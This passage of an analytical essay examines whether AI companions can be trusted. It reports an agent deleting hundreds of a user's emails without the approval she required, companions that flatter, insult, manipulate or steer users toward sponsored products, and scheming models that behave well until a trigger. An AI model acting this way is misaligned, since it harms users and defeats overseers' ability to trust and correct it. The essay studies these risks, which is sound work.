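Even training that doesn't involve asking users for approval can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite a chatbot's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the meaning and the facts. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with known answers. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories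 and 4.9 on trivia.

The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30, which must describe particular models and conditions rather than the typical effect. The study is important for companions because the gap in wrong answers between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when it contained a mistaken belief. A sad user who suggested that the Earth was flat could get sympathy and agreement in the same sentence.

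To check that retraining alone was not the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also refused harmful requests as reliably as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a provider running the usual checks might miss the problem. One possible cause is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and the models learned both habits together.

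The researchers built these models themselves, and commercial companions may use more sophisticated training that avoids the problem. They also warn that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. Such messages are probably quite common among people who confide in a companion, though they may be rare with office assistants.

According to Business Standard, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide this from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. She died in February 2026, aged 31. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The two studies make it plausible that a chatbot would reassure someone in her position, but they can't establish what caused her death.

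### The instruction that disappeared

A companion with no bad habits can still do damage if an important sentence is no longer in the text the model is given. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own through a person's computer and accounts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her posts about it.

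Yue had told the agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task, such as reading thousands of emails, fills the window, the software compacts the older text into a shorter summary, and the model continues from there. The summary keeps what seems important and drops the rest. If it includes that the agent is clearing out an inbox but omits that the owner wants to approve each step, the model no longer has that condition to follow.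 The original request may still exist in a log on the computer, but the model isn't reading the log.

This diagnosis doesn't explain everything. Yue said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also explains the first deletion better than it explains why the agent kept going when she tried to stop it from her phone. Perhaps the software did not pass her new messages to the model until it had finished what it was doing, but her posts do not establish that.

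Even so, failure fits the episode much better than disloyalty. Deleting the emails benefited nobody. The agent did it openly, as part of a task she had given it, and better information would have corrected it. When she confronted it afterwards, it agreed that it had broken her rule and promised to follow it in future. That doesn't show that it knowingly disobeyed, because her complaint had just put the rule back into the text the model was reading. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, classes the event as a malfunction but describes the agent as ignoring her commands. If her diagnosis is right, that description is misleading, at least for her original instruction.

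A person in Ines's position could suffer the same loss without deleting anything. She might tell her companion in January never to mention her illness to her mother, then let it answer her mother's messages in June. By then, a summary may have replaced the January conversation and left out her request. If the companion mentioned her illness as a result, she would feel betrayed.

### Cruel replies

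Sycophancy and lost instructions do not explain why some companions insult their users. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and on 7 October his office released the complaint without its earlier redactions. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* (2026), a syndicated report, describes the new details. The state alleges that in 2025, when a user felt bad about their appearance, one chatbot called them ugly and advised them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The complaint also claims that the company designed its products to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

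These are allegations. Character.AI has said it prioritises the safety of its users, and it did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the filing. It is also unclear how the chatbots came to produce these messages. As with the companion that threatened to kill itself, the user may have picked a character written that way, or an investigator may have been testing what the chatbot would say.

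According to the filing, a user wrote to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If that is true, the company received at least one warning about a chatbot's harmful behaviour.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) gathered 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, which 10,149 people had posted to the app's main Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. It classed 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour. People post screenshots of what is funny, touching or shocking, and nobody knows how many ordinary conversations went unposted, so this figure doesn't show how often Replika behaved harmfully overall.

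The label "harmful" also covers many kinds of behavior. About a third of the harmful excerpts involved harassment or violence, often in role-play, and some users had handed their Replika a virtual gun to see what it would do. Nearly a fifth were misinformation, such as the claim that the French Open is a golf tournament. Manipulation, the category closest to betrayal, accounted for only 3.5%, and part of that was Replika prompting users to buy it virtual outfits.

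The total is also doubtful because GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more readily than the human coders did. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harm in 454 (22.7%). GPT-4o coded the other 33,390 alone, and it must have found harm in nearly 30% of them for the whole set to reach 29.3%. Its agreement with the researchers on the hand-coded sample was acceptable but far from perfect.

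The excerpts still show what a companion can say. One user's Replika claimed to have had sex with others and enjoyed it, which left the user feeling deeply hurt and betrayed. The claim was false, and the model had only continued a conversation about a romance in the way that such conversations sometimes go. A companion can make a user feel this betrayed without having a hidden goal or doing anything except writing a sentence.

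Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes a separate study of Replika, in which users reported sexual harassment whether they had set the companion up as a sibling, a mentor or a partner. The harassment continued after they told it to stop. Razi, one of the researchers, suspects that the training data contained similar exchanges that other users had not minded. If so, the company had trained the companion to treat everyone the way those users liked to be treated. Her suggestion is plausible and fits the fact that the harassment occurred across relationship settings, but confirming it would require access to the data.

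### Goals of the machine's own

The more alarming Replika excerpts are weak evidence of what the system will do. One Replika wrote that it would kill the humans because they were evil, but models learn from text that includes a century of stories about murderous robots, and forum users had made a game of provoking such replies.

People are also quick to see an agent behind events. Freire and colleagues discuss a theory from the study of religion that this tendency survived because failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a rustling bush for one wastes only a moment. That may be a good reason to look twice at a companion that behaves oddly, but it is no reason to think the suspicion is usually right. Freire and colleagues also propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but gets those goals from human design and use. Most companions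 that run errands would fit this description.

The best evidence here that training can produce a hidden goal is still the work of Williams and colleagues. Their models acted as if they were after approval, found different ways to get it from different people and hid facts that would have lost them a thumbs-up. In this "as-if" sense they had a goal, and nobody had chosen to have users harmed for it. But the researchers trained the models on conversations of only one or two exchanges, and nothing carried over between conversations. When they tried up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to the weakness of their method, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A companion with months of memory could also pursue a goal from one conversation to the next, which these models could not.

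In the 2026 incidents where AI agents exceeded their authority, they acted mainly against third parties. Such an agent may be pursuing its task with too little regard for anyone else. That is dangerous, and a reason to worry about Paul as well as Ines, but it is different from turning on the person who set the task. In the inbox case, the agent did harm its own user, but a lost instruction explains the damage without assuming the agent had an aim of its own.

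No documented case appears to show a system keeping up a plan against its own user, except in experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. To establish such a case, an investigator would first need to rule out simpler causes and then show that the same aim persisted across separate conversations, to the user's detriment. Even the accusations that surfaced in October 2026 fall well short of this standard. Kentucky blames a defective product and a company that wanted engagement, and the Wan family blames a chatbot that kept reassuring their daughter.

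So when a companion harms someone and no outsider is involved, the cause is much more likely to be flattery, imitation or a lost instruction than a scheme by the companion itself. As with planted loyalties, the lack of known cases of such scheming is only mildly reassuring, because a scheming system might behave well until it could safely do harm.

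## Why is obedience weak evidence of loyalty?

For eight months Ines's companion did as she asked. It drafted her letters and moved her appointments, and she had no complaint until it advised her about Paul. That record is some evidence of loyalty, but it is much stronger evidence of competence, because a disloyal companion could have served her just as well up to now.

Obedience means doing what one is told, whatever the reason for doing it. A soldier may dig a trench because he believes in the war, because he fears a court martial or because he is a spy hoping for a post at headquarters. His officer sees the same trench each time. For a companion, the argument goes like this:

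1. A loyal companion carries out ordinary requests because they serve the user.
2. A companion with a hidden goal usually has reason to carry them out too. If it failed at them, the user would leave or the provider would retrain it, and it would lose the access it needs to pursue the goal.
3. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation.
4. So obedience separates the two companions only on occasions when the disloyal one would have acted differently, and those are the occasions when disloyalty would pay.

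Developers retrain companions that botch ordinary requests, and customers stop using them, so any disloyal companion still in use probably handles such requests well. Step 2 therefore doesn't require the companion to be cunning.

Statisticians express step 3 as a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a piece of evidence if the companion has a hidden goal, divided by its probability if the companion has none. Suppose either kind of companion would book Ines's dental appointments correctly 99 times out of 100. The ratio is 1, so correct bookings, however many, don't change the odds that her companion has a hidden goal. Now suppose she asks whether to switch to a cheaper rival. A loyal companion might answer honestly 95% of the time, and one with a hidden goal of keeping her subscribed only 20%. The ratio for an honest answer is about 0.21, so one such answer cuts the odds of that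 goal to about a fifth of what they were.

Asking a companion whether it is loyal helps little, since a disloyal one would also say yes. Center for Humane Technology's *Claude, The Doctor Will See You Now* describes how a chatbot kept assuring David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher known as Davidad, that it was curious and trustworthy. He came to think that no single question could distinguish a very good method actor from the actual character.

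### Whose orders, and which ones

A record of obeying Ines also doesn't show whether the companion puts her first. It may put the provider first, or someone who has planted a loyalty in it, and this would show only when their wishes conflict with hers, which may be rare. If the system prompt tells the companion to discourage cancellations, it could obey her 500 times on matters the provider doesn't care about, such as which dentist she sees, and first put the provider ahead of her when she tries to cancel. Even then she might not recognise the conflict, because a companion that says it can't find the cancellation page just looks incompetent.

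Ines may also ask for something that isn't good for her. Suppose that at midnight, furious, she tells the companion to send Paul a message ending their friendship. An obedient companion would send it, but a loyal one might offer to hold it until morning.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modeled this problem mathematically. A person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot decides each time whether to comply. Both want what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is, and she sometimes gives the wrong order. The chance that she orders a particular action is proportional to e^(v/β), where v is what the action is worth to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If the robot has two possible actions, worth 2 and 0 to her, she orders the better one about 73% of the time when β is 2 and about 98% of the time when β is 0.5.

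In the model, one robot always obeys a person's orders. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then takes whichever action looks best on that estimate. If the second robot makes the best possible use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the first, because obeying is one of the options it considers. Milli and colleagues prove that this ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a wrong one. In their simulations, which had ten possible actions and used a simpler method of estimating what the person wanted, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. A person who made more mistakes eventually gained more from such a robot, although the robot took longer to learn from her orders.

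All this assumes that the robot is right about which things matter to people. When the researchers left some of the things the person cared about out of the robot's model, the robot overrode good orders and could do worse than if it had obeyed. A companion that knew Ines cared about sleep and money, but didn't take old friendships into account, might cancel a late dinner with Paul. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less damage and made the robot more obedient.

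The researchers therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys while calculating what it would otherwise have done. With their preferred estimation method, a robot that has the right picture should almost always follow a person's first order. If the robot often calculates that it should override that order, its picture is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err towards obedience for now.

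The robot in the model is always on the person's side, so the model can't be used to spot one that isn't. It also leaves out the obvious third option of asking the person. But it shows that a loyal companion will sometimes disobey. If Ines's companion has never questioned an order in eight months, either she has given no bad orders or it has carried them out. Disobedience is also ambiguous, since a companion that understands her and one that is working against her may both hold back a message she wanted sent.

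### An enemy who tells the truth

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) works out when a disloyal adviser should behave well. In Sobel's basic model, an adviser learns a fact that another person needs and reports it to her, truthfully or not. She decides how far to rely on the report and then finds out whether it was true. They do this repeatedly, with more at stake in some rounds than in others. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She does not know which, and no contract binds him.

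The friend tells the truth, and so does the enemy as long as the stakes are small compared with what the listener's trust will be worth to him later. Once the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies, and the listener never believes him again.

Suppose Ines receives advice in two rounds, with £20 at stake in the first and £5,000 in the second. She gains the amount at stake if she follows true advice and loses it if she follows false advice. The enemy's gains and losses are the reverse of hers. She stops listening after one lie.

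- If the enemy lies at once, he gains £20 and nothing more.
- If he tells the truth first and lies second, he loses £20, then gains £5,000, and ends £4,980 ahead.

So he waits. If the £5,000 came first, he would lie immediately. In general, he waits when the later stake is more than twice the present one.

Ines starts out 90% sure that her adviser is a friend. A friend and an enemy would both tell the truth in the first round, so she should still be 90% sure after it. Following the advice in the second round is worth £4,000 to her on average (90% of £5,000 minus 10% of £5,000), so she follows it. This is the right decision given what she knows, but it still carries a 10% chance of losing £5,000.

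A good record is sometimes evidence of loyalty. For some intermediate stakes, an enemy's best strategy is to choose at random whether to lie in early rounds, so an adviser who tells the truth throughout these rounds is more likely to be a friend. Sobel therefore treats consistent reliability as a real way to become credible, and says it can support long partnerships without contracts.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, later applied the pattern to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend and partnerships last "until someone cashes in". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) studied a spy who holds back secret information to appear ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly. They summarize earlier research as showing that people typically build trust before exploiting it, and that the exploitation then destroys the trust.

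Salonen and Wiberg defend game theory as a tool for analysis but warn against taking it as a description of how people behave. Readers should treat Sobel's result as the same kind of tool. It shows what a patient enemy would do, but does not estimate how many advisers are enemies.

The model also depends on the lie being discovered. An enemy who can do harm unnoticed has no reason to wait. For example, secret surveillance could have begun on Ines's first evening and she would still have had eight good months, since a clean record shows only that nobody noticed any harm.

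### What 500 clean occasions show

A waiting companion behaves loyally until some condition is met, such as a large transfer of money, a particular name or a date. Suppose that before Ines uses her companion, she thinks it is 90% likely to be loyal, 9% likely to be erratic and 1% likely to be waiting. The loyal companion never harms her. The erratic one has no hidden goal but does harm on a random 1% of occasions. The waiting one does no harm until its condition is met, which has not happened yet.

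She then has 500 occasions without harm, or about two a day for eight months. She updates each figure by multiplying it by the chance that a companion of that kind would produce such a record. That chance is 1 for the loyal and waiting companions, and 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.0066, for the erratic one. The results are 90, 0.06 and 1, and she divides each by their total to get the new percentages.

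| Occasions without harm | Loyal | Erratic | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 3.5% | 1.06% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 0.065% | 1.10% |
| No limit | 98.9% | 0% | 1.10% |

The record has nearly ruled out the erratic companion. The waiting companion has become slightly more likely because it gained a share of the probability the erratic one lost. It remains one-ninetieth as probable as the loyal companion, however long the clean record grows. After about 220 clean occasions, it becomes more probable than the erratic companion.

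Ines is therefore much safer on an ordinary request, where the chance of harm falls from 0.09% to less than 0.001%. But if the next request meets the waiting companion's condition, the chance of harm is about 1.1%, the same as before the 500 occasions.

The result changes if some of the occasions were tempting. Suppose ten of the 500 each had an independent 50% chance of setting off a waiting companion. Such a companion would pass all ten about one time in a thousand, so the probability that Ines has one falls from 1% to about 0.001%. Real temptations are seldom independent, since a companion that ignores one chance to take £50 will probably ignore the next. Even so, the few occasions when Ines was exposed deserve more weight than the hundreds when she was not.

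Engineers use the rule of three for records like this. If something has worked n times without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p that would produce a clean run 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/n when p is small. For 500 occasions without a failure, the limit is 0.6%.

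After 500 clean occasions, someone who began by thinking every failure rate from zero to 100% equally likely should give only about even odds that the next 500 will all be clean too. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, Ines would need about 300,000 clean occasions, which would take her 41 years at 20 requests an evening.

Software engineers ran into the same limit with systems on which lives depend. Some of these had to have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, which led Littlewood and Strigini to ask whether anyone could demonstrate such a figure (*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, 1993; *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). By the rule of three, testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. They also considered other evidence, such as models of the system's structure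 and its makers' use of good engineering practice, and concluded that combining the different kinds of evidence would help, but not enough.

The rule of three also assumes that future occasions resemble past ones, which is reasonable for a companion that makes mistakes at random. A waiting companion violates this assumption by definition, because the occasion that triggers its betrayal differs from all earlier ones in the one respect that matters, so 300,000 dental appointments are no better evidence of its loyalty than 500.

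### Can a companion wait?

One reply is that a disloyal companion would find it hard to wait for the right moment to betray its user. The enemy in Sobel's model remembers what he has said, wants the same thing throughout and expects to be there when the stakes rise. Many companions begin each conversation with only a few notes about the last one, and a provider may replace the model within a year. A model likely to be replaced before its chance came would gain little by waiting.

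If Ines's companion were cultivating her for months and adapting its approach as it went, it would need to carry its plan from one conversation to the next, probably in its memory, where somebody could find it. This is a good reason to doubt that a companion has a long private plan, especially if it is a chat companion that keeps no memory and has no tools. The argument is weaker for an assistant that can write its own notes, read them back and act through her accounts.

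But a companion can wait without having a plan. A planted loyalty to one bank, triggered by any mention of a mortgage, is part of the model, so it needs no memory to last the years that may pass before Ines mentions one. The models trained on simulated thumbs-ups also needed no memory to single out the vulnerable 2% of users. So the reply fails for planted loyalties and for learned habits that depend on a rare cue.

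It also overlooks the provider, which resembles Sobel's enemy more closely than any current model does. A company has a memory, a stable interest in revenue and the ability to change the companion whenever it likes. It can attract customers with a generous, honest service, then edit the system prompt to make more money from them. Bils and colleagues mention research on firms that build a reputation for quality to attract customers or to exploit them later. The companion could have been loyal until the change. Ines's good months would then be sound evidence about the old version but very little evidence about the new one.

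### People earn trust in the same way

Another reply is that we trust people on similar evidence. Nobody requires a babysitter to behave well on 300,000 occasions before trusting them. If the argument made it unreasonable to trust a companion that had behaved well on 500 occasions, it would make friendship unreasonable too.

The reply is right that trust does not require proof. In the example, Ines ends up 98.8% sure that her companion is loyal, which is easily enough to let it book a dentist appointment. Whether it is enough to trust it with her savings depends on what she could lose and gain.

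A person's record usually contains better evidence of loyalty than an AI companion's. Ines has seen friends give up a weekend to help her move, and she knows an accountant who could have skimmed small sums for years and did not. In both cases, loyalty conflicted with self-interest. A companion that stays up with her until two in the morning gives up nothing, and its provider may even profit from it. Ines also knows what tempts people and how they tend to behave when they have something to hide, but she has no such experience with neural networks.

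People also change more slowly than AI companions can. A provider can replace a companion's model overnight and keep the same name, voice and memories.

In one respect, a companion's record is better evidence than the single record of Ines's friend, because the same model may talk to a million people. If one user in a thousand met the condition a disloyal companion was waiting for, it would have betrayed about a thousand users, and some of them would probably have noticed. This gives Ines some protection against a common trigger, such as the mention of a mortgage, if the harm is visible and users compare their experiences. It gives her much less protection against a trigger aimed at a handful of people or a condition that nobody has met yet.

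### What the training can tell

If a record of good behaviour doesn't change the probability that a companion is waiting to betray its user, the initial estimate of that probability matters a great deal. Learning how the provider trained the model can change this estimate. If Ines learned that her provider had never rewarded the model for keeping users online, she might cut her initial estimate from 1% to 0.1%. No amount of ordinary good behaviour could justify that tenfold reduction. She might instead raise her estimate if she learned that the provider had trained the model on users' thumbs-ups.

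This reply works for goals that arise by accident, if someone independent can check the account of how the companion was trained. For most companions, Ines has only the provider's word, which is least reliable when the provider is the suspect. The reply fails against a planted loyalty, because whoever planted it would leave it out of the documentation.

How likely training is to produce a waiting companion by accident is a matter of dispute. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the most worrying form, an AI system that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He calls such a system a schemer. It would have to meet three requirements:

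- It understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the stretch of time over which the training rewards it.
- It performs well because it expects this to bring power later, which would serve its longer-term goal.

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied real-world tasks. He adds that he is "just pulling a number from my gut".

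He is concerned mainly because many different goals would lead to scheming. A system that wanted more money for a company, more copies of itself or more prime numbers could score highly by behaving well until training ended. A system that behaves well for any other reason needs a much more specific goal to score as highly. This is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

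Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives nonsense for the rest, so by counting alone the network should have failed on new problems, but it didn't. Bad solutions are also within reach of training. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

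Belrose and Pope trace the error to the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This assumption gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

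Their parody refutes the simple counting argument. Training clearly and strongly favors some of the solutions that fit its data, and counting can't show which ones. But the parody doesn't show that training rules out schemers. A network that has learned addition gives right answers on new problems, and a schemer also keeps behaving well in new situations until it has an opportunity to betray its users. According to a comment published with the essay, the counting argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add when the possibilities are weighted by simplicity, but it still leaves room for schemers, because a schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers in training.

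Other considerations favour Belrose and Pope. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which uses effort the model could have put into the task. Carlsmith himself guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals. He also doubts that behaving well would reliably protect a schemer's goal, since training keeps adjusting the model and may change the goal anyway. And Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to answer similar inputs in similar ways, whereas a schemer has to change its conduct abruptly on a subtle cue. The models that misled 2% of their simulated users show that training can produce such a switch. But switching raised those models' training scores, whereas a schemer's switch would never happen during training and so could not be rewarded.

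Their deeper disagreement is about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope treat an AI system's goals as a way of classifying its behaviour, so in their view a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals for all practical purposes. That may be a fair standard for most software, but it is less comforting to Ines, because a companion waiting to betray her behaves differently from a loyal one only in a situation she is unlikely to meet on most days.

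The 0.1% estimate seems too confident because it rests mainly on the failure of arguments for scheming, with only a sketch of the evidence that training works against it. The 25% estimate seems a poor guide to most companions because it applies only to a model that meets all of Carlsmith's conditions. The estimates differ by a factor of 250, and experience with a well-behaved companion would not bring them closer. If Ines had used either as her starting figure for a waiting companion, with the erratic share still at 9%, 500 clean occasions would have raised 0.1% to 0.11% and 25% to 27%.

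The lower estimate is probably more accurate for a companion that only chats and was trained on short exchanges, since Carlsmith also expects less scheming from training on shorter tasks. It is harder to say which estimate fits an assistant trained on long tasks. Carlsmith worries in particular about companies that train models to pursue distant results, such as making money over the next year, and a provider that rewarded a model for keeping customers subscribed over a year would be doing something similar. The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their authority show that such systems can overreach, but an agent that oversteps in the middle of a task is not waiting for a later opportunity. Neither estimate covers a loyalty that someone planted or a change that the provider made on purpose.

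## What signs point to a hidden harmful goal, and do people notice them?

Ines could not tell from eight months of good behaviour whether her companion was waiting to betray her. Its advice to drop Paul might be better evidence, if companions with a hidden goal give such advice much more often than companions without one. A sign with this property has a high likelihood ratio, even if it doesn't look alarming. The line "I will never let you go" frightens people, but it is weak evidence because ordinary models write such lines whenever a conversation turns into a romance. It may deserve less attention than a companion leaving out the cheapest plan when it compares subscriptions for her, which wouldn't frighten anyone.

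### How much one sign is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 companions has a hidden goal, and a certain sign appears in 60% of those and 5% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 12. Out of 100,000 companions, 100 have a hidden goal, and 60 of them show the sign. Of the other 99,900, 4,995 also show it. A companion that shows the sign therefore has about a 1.2% chance (60 in 5,055) of having a hidden goal.

The 60% is the chance of seeing the sign if there is a hidden goal, not the chance of a hidden goal once someone has seen the sign. Seeing the sign raised the probability of a hidden goal almost twelvefold, but from a very low starting point. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to about 13%, and a third to about 63%, but only if the signs are independent, which they seldom are. For example, a companion that agrees with whatever Ines feels will criticize Paul, her sister and her boss whenever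 she is upset with them, so sycophancy explains all three signs.

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the first, one in 1,000. That may be too high for companions with a scheme of their own, but it is surely too low for companions that steer users to make money for the provider, since five of the six apps that De Freitas and others tested sent manipulative replies when users said goodbye. If one companion in five steered its users for money, the same sign would make that explanation 75% likely. So Ines could reasonably suspect the company even if the same evidence left it very unlikely that the companion had a scheme of its own.

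### The signs in order

Nobody appears to have measured these likelihood ratios for companions in everyday use, so any ranking is a judgement. The table lists the signs from strongest to weakest, and the first five are much stronger than the rest.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The companion claims to have done something, and outside records contradict it | A tool failed, and the model continued as if it had worked |
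| Its advice on unrelated questions keeps favouring the same party | The user asks in the same mood each time, and the companion agrees with her |
| It repeatedly leaves out the same facts | Its training predates them, or it has no access to them |
| It asks for secrecy or urges distance from friends | It is playing a jealous lover, or the friend really is harmful |
| It presses the user about money or about leaving | The user picked a clingy character, or the bill really is due |
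| It refuses a request | A safety rule covers the topic, perhaps clumsily |
| It makes ordinary mistakes | It has a wrong note in memory, or it guessed |
| It makes sinister remarks | It is imitating fiction about machines |
| It "confesses" to a secret plan | The user asked a leading question |
| It acts the villain in role-play | The user asked for a villain |

Claims that the records contradict need the least interpretation. If the companion says it sent Paul a birthday message and Ines's sent folder is empty, the claim was false, whatever the reason. A single case is still weak evidence of a hidden goal, because models often report success after a tool has failed. The evidence would be much stronger if her messages to the dentist always arrived and her messages to Paul did not.

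One-sided advice is evidence of a hidden goal when the questions are unrelated. Ines might ask whether to join a choir, accept a job in another town and renew her premium plan. If every answer leaves her with free evenings and an active subscription, the provider clearly benefits. Her anger at Paul can't explain the answer about the choir, although she may have wanted to stay at home and the companion may have agreed to please her.

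Omissions should rank high for a similar reason, but they are hard to spot because the user has to know the missing fact already. A request for secrecy matters because it excludes the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. "Don't tell Paul what we talk about" is hard to justify unless the user is planning something like a surprise party. Advice to keep away from somebody is weaker evidence, since a loyal friend might say the same to a person with a violent partner.

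Pressure on users to spend money or not to leave is good evidence of a commercial motive but poor evidence of a more unusual one. This sign ranks fifth only because a commercial motive is easy to guess and therefore barely hidden.

The remaining signs have ratios close to 1. A refusal may even count slightly against a hidden goal, because a companion trying to keep someone's trust would have reason to be helpful. Confessions are unreliable because models tend to agree with users. Someone who asks "You've been lying to me for months, haven't you?" may get a remorseful yes from a companion that hasn't lied. Denials are also unreliable, since researchers have built models that do not admit to their hidden behaviours.

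### Misconduct is not the same as a hidden goal

Companions can behave very badly without one. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten language models for 13 kinds of misconduct, a list that came from the earlier study of Replika screenshots:

- sexual misconduct, verbal abuse, hate speech and physical aggression, which includes simulated violence
- antisocial behaviour such as helping with theft, encouragement of substance abuse, and encouragement of self-harm or suicide
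- disregard for the user's feelings, and infidelity, meaning conduct that a user could reasonably take for cheating
- control, which covers open commands, threats and restrictions
- manipulation, which covers gaslighting, induced guilt, loyalty tests and pressure to spend
- misinformation, including false claims about what the companion can do or whether anyone is monitoring the conversation
- privacy violations, such as asking for sensitive details that the task does not need

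The last four overlap most with the stronger signs in the table. Most of the others are harmful but easy to see. For example, a companion that insults its user does little to appear to serve her.

In the tests, one language model played the user and another played the companion. The companion misbehaved in 9.8% of conversations with a single exchange and in 28.1% of those with seven. In the seven-exchange conversations that went wrong, the misbehavior began with the companion's first reply only 16% of the time, so a user learns little from briefly trying a new companion. The models' average failure rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, but even GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the infidelity tests.

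These percentages do not measure how often companions misbehave with real people, because the simulated user had instructions to press for a particular kind of misconduct, and Liao and colleagues chose the simulator that provoked the most failures. In a smaller comparison, changing only the model that played the user moved the failure rate from 5.1% to 18.7%. The companions received a character description but no secret objective, and pressure from the conversation was still enough to produce manipulation and control. Those behaviours are therefore weaker evidence of a hidden goal than they sound.

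### Shoppers who did not notice the salesman

To test whether people notice a chatbot's hidden goal, researchers have to give it one and then ask users whether they noticed. In the largest such test with full results, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and picked one, expecting to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

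| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

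About 61% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. The chatbot thus changed the choices of roughly 40 people in 100, a very large effect for a conversation in a study that took about 11 minutes. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

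The detection accuracy of 17.9% is the average of all participants' scores, not the share of people who noticed. After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said no scored zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those books that were sponsored. A person who named four books and was right about three would score 75%.

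The two parts of the score show that most participants never became suspicious, but those who did were usually right about what the chatbot was selling. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported any bias, and on average 80.1% of the books those participants named were sponsored. With the subtle one, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

The score of 35.1% with labels seems strangely low, since those participants had been warned and could see which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. If so, the score understates what these participants knew but may accurately reflect what they inferred from the labels.

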